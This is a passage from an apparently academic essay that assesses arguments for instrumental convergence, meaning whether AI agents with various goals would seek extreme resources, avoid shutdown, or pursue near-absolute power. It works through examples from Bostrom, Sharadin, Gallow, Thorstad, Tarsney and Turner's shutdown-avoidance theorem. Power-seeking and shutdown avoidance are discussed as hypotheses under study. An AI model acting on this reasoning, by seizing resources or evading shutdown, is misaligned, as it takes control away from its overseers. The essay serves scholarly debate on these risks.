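This objection works even if promotion is not contrastive. Suppose an agent's chance of getting the gum is 0 with no money, 0.99 with a dollar and 0.99 with a million, and it can have either sum for free. On Schroeder's baseline (doing nothing) and Elson's (the worst available option), taking the million promotes the agent's goal. On Finlay's, taking the million doesn't promote the goal if the agent would otherwise have taken the dollar. On Lin's, it does if there was some chance that the agent would take no money.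 So whether the second premise is true of this goal depends on the account. But the million and the dollar rank equally on all of them, so none gives us reason to expect the agent to prefer the million.

### Counting sand

Sharadin also tests the argument on an account that considers only fit, not probability. If you have a million dollars, gaining one more does not make the world a better match for the goal of buying gum. An agent that wants to count every grain of sand on a beach has not counted any more grains just by acquiring a warehouse full of counting machines. On this account, resources promote a goal only if the goal itself involves having them.

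That is true, but it makes the account a poor test of Bostrom's argument, since by the same reasoning, filling the tank would not promote Sharadin's trip to the State Fair. Sharadin accepts that machines could make a full count more likely, but says appealing to this brings back probabilism and its problems. In a note, he adds that expected fit faces the same criticism.

This is right for gum, because expected fit equals probability when a goal is all-or-nothing, but it is only partly right for sand. Suppose fit is the share of the grains that the agent counts, and the agent can count 60% of them with moderate resources and all of them with extreme resources. If acquiring resources has no downside, then acquiring extreme rather than moderate resources raises expected fit from 0.6 to 1, so the dangerous comparison is true even though the goal does not mention resources.

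To resist this, Sharadin needs a different point, which he makes about open-ended goals such as calculating pi. He argues that having extreme resources may be better than having moderate ones, but pursuing them is harder and can fail in worse ways. He would happily have many millions of dollars, but would rather not pursue them. Gallow similarly says in *Instrumental Divergence* that trying to become a billionaire would take too much time and probably fail.

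Suppose, then, that moderate resources are safe to acquire, but an attempt to acquire extreme ones succeeds only 30% of the time. If it fails, people shut the agent down before it has counted anything. Different measures of success now favour different choices:

| What the agent maximises | Moderate resources | Extreme resources | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of counting every grain | 0 | 0.3 | Extreme |
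| Probability of counting at least half | 1 | 0.3 | Moderate |
| Expected share counted | 0.6 | 0.3 | Moderate |
| Expected cube of the share counted | 0.216 | 0.3 | Extreme |

An agent that maximises the expected share should try for extreme resources only if the attempt has more than a 60% chance of success. Moderate resources can never produce a complete count, so an agent that maximises the probability of one should try however small the chance is, which makes it the more dangerous agent for this goal.

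An agent that maximizes expected value can be just as reckless when its goal has no upper limit. Suppose it values every digit of pi equally, and extreme resources would let it calculate a million times as many digits as moderate ones. Trying for extreme resources then has the higher expected value if the chance of success is above one in a million. If the value of extra digits levelled off, so that moderate resources already achieved 60% of the highest possible value, the agent would again need a 60% chance.

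Sharadin also replies that Bostrom would have to show that superintelligent agents are likely to have open-ended goals. This is a fair objection to a claim about almost all goals, but it is less reassuring if designers choose open-ended goals on purpose. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, mentions maximising the time people spend watching videos as a goal that designers could specify badly. But Thorstad doubts that advanced systems would need goals stated so crudely, since language models already understand many of the limits that people leave unstated.

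Bostrom expects the cost of resources to fall as technology improves. Once an agent could build a probe that copied itself, it could gather resources from much of the universe after one successful launch. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use those resources to defend the planet or to plan better. Gallow objects that a cost is something the agent does not want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about its desires. This objection is a good one for costs such as time and effort, which an agent may or may not mind. But the chance that an attempt will fail depends mostly on the abilities of the agent and its opponents, and greater intelligence could well reduce it. Bostrom allows that agents without technology that makes expansion easy, or with equally powerful rivals, may not find expansion worthwhile.

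### Residual doubt

One reply to Sharadin about easy goals is that an agent can rarely be certain that it has achieved or will achieve its goal, so more resources might always help a little. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check that it had counted correctly, then check again, and so on. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, describes an enchanted broom that has to fill a cauldron. If the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it will look for ways to use any spare resources to become surer.

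Suppose that moderate resources give an agent a 0.999 chance of getting its gum and extreme resources give it a 0.9999 chance. On both the probability account and expected fit, acquiring extreme rather than moderate resources promotes even this goal. If the agent cares about nothing else, and the extra resources bring no cost, delay or risk, the gain of 0.0009 is enough to make it choose the extreme resources.

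But it takes very little to outweigh such a gain:

- If getting the gum is worth $1 to the agent, the extra resources are worth at most 0.09 cents.
- If trying to get the resources carries a risk r of losing the gum altogether, the agent's chance becomes (1 − r) × 0.9999. This is above 0.999 only if r is below about 0.0009, or one in 1,100.
- If the agent discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, waiting one extra step lowers the value of the better chance to 0.9989, so it should buy the gum now.

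Further checks are worth even less. If each one removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, the first adds 0.0009 to the probability, the second 0.00009 and the third 0.000009. No number of checks can add more than 0.001. An agent that loses 0.00005 of the goal's value with every check should therefore stop after two.

The extra resources must also achieve something that the agent could not achieve with fewer. An agent that is unsure whether it counted 32 paperclips correctly can count them again without taking over a factory, and a second count might remove most of the doubt.

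Bostrom says only that the paperclip agent would keep acquiring resources as long as doing so had no relevant downside and no alternative had higher expected utility. The reply succeeds against Sharadin's claim that extreme resources make no difference to easy goals, but it shows that they matter only to an agent with almost nothing to lose. An agent with a single goal and overwhelming power might be in that position, but one that also cares about other things usually would not be. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An agent could place some value on these things and still accept a small harm for a large gain, but reducing its remaining doubt about gum would bring only a tiny gain.

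### Drawing desires at random

Sharadin asks which goals resources would promote. Another approach starts with an agent that maximises expected utility, supposes that we know nothing about its desires, and asks what it will probably do. (Whether trained agents maximise anything is a separate question.)

Gallow represents an agent's desires by giving each possible world a number for how well it satisfies them. The numbers are random, and they meet three conditions:

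- Every world has the same average number.
- A number is as likely to be a given amount above that average as the same amount below it.
- Learning the number for one world reveals nothing about the number for another.

Under these conditions, for any two acts, an agent is as likely to prefer the first as the second. If we reflect the utilities of all the worlds about their average, so that each above-average world becomes equally far below average, the agent's preference between the two acts reverses, and the reflected utilities are just as likely as the original ones. This holds for both evidential and causal decision theory, since each calculates an act's expected utility by weighting the same utilities with its own probabilities.

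This compares only two acts, or two complete plans, so it doesn't by itself refute instrumental convergence. To predict whether an agent will acquire resources first, we need to know how many of its plans begin that way. In Gallow's example, an agent can each day take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Suppose there are ten prizes, the agent knows what they all are, and it must take one by the tenth day. It is as likely to prefer the first prize to any particular later one as the reverse. But it will take the first prize only if it likes that one best, so if the values it assigns to the prizes all come from the same normal distribution, there is a 90% chance that it will wait on the first day. If acquiring tools were the only way to reach the later prizes, the agent would probably acquire the tools.

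Gallow accepts this and finds that random desires favour acts that allow more choices later. He also finds that they favour acts that leave less to chance, when the numbers are normally distributed, and, in many decisions, acts that keep one's desires unchanged. On the last bias, Rhyss (2025) argues in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals.

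Gallow doubts that any of these biases makes human extinction likely. An agent that wants more choices might prefer a world with people in it, because other agents create more decisions. Wanting more choices can also lead an agent to risk its own survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. An agent with random desires is much more likely to play, because playing can lead to further choices.

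The number of future choices also depends on how we divide them up. Thorstad discusses a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 about reinforcement learning environments with a finite number of states and discounted rewards. If one part of an environment offers the agent a copy of everything it could do in another part, and more, then most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states will favour the first part or favour neither. Designers often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent cannot leave, so the theorem implies that optimal agents will usually avoid it.

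Thorstad replaces this state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most rewards favour going there, so we could remove the danger by telling agents about it. If that sounds absurd because a sensible agent would value all those states about equally, then the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

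These results also depend on how we sample the desires. Gallow's third condition implies that we can't predict whether an agent would like a world with a million and one paperclips from whether it likes one with a million. Real goals are rarely like that, and designers do not choose goals at random.

### What more power is worth

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of instrumental convergence with weaker assumptions about desires. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, that its utilities will not change, and that it faces a finite series of choices leading to a finite number of outcomes. We know that the agent is not indifferent between all the outcomes, but we cannot rule out any other utility function and have no reason to expect it to favour one outcome over another. Tarsney does not assume that the utilities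 of different outcomes are independent.

Tarsney measures power by the lotteries an agent can choose between, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly observe that free extra options cannot lower the best expected value an agent can achieve, though they need not raise it.

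A stronger result applies when the more powerful position lets the agent take any lottery available in the weaker position and move a little probability from any outcome to any other. The agent is then almost certain to choose more power because, whatever it wants, it can improve on the best lottery from the weaker position by moving probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. This holds for both all-or-nothing and graded goals, so it doesn't matter here whether the agent raises probability or expected value.

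It does matter for how much risk the agent will accept. Suppose the weaker position is worth v to the agent, the stronger one is worth w, and a failed attempt to reach the stronger one is worth 0. The attempt is worthwhile if the risk of failure is below

1 − v/w.

For the gum, v is 0.999 and w is 0.9999, so the agent should accept a risk of at most 0.09%. For the expected share of sand, v is 0.6 and w is 1, so the limit is 40%. For the probability of counting every grain, v is 0, and the agent should accept any risk short of certain failure. The stronger position is better in all three cases, but how dangerous the agent is depends on how well the weaker position already scores by the agent's own measure.

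Tarsney admits that real choices rarely meet the conditions of these results, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. Treating resources as useful for absolutely any end is also an idealisation. And no ranking of positions by power can predict the preferences of random agents in every case. Suppose there are ten outcomes, and an agent can have one of two powers:

- It can rule out one outcome, leaving the others with a probability of 1/9 each.
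- It can raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving the others with 1/12 each.

An agent that would be happy with any outcome except one should choose the first power, which guarantees it a good outcome, while the second gives it an 11/12 chance of one. An agent that wants only one outcome should choose the second power, which gives it a 1/4 chance of getting that outcome, compared with 1/9 for the first. We cannot say which power is greater without knowing what sorts of goals agents tend to have.

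The problem mostly disappears for near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent that maximises expected utility would find this attractive, unless it can already expect a very good result or would have to give up a lot to get it. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining such power than about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have strong rivals.

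An agent can gain power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all of whom would go along with anyone's suggestion. Each has absolute power over the toppings, and nobody has lost any. But if agents want different things and will not give way, one agent can be sure of getting what it wants only if the others cannot stop it.
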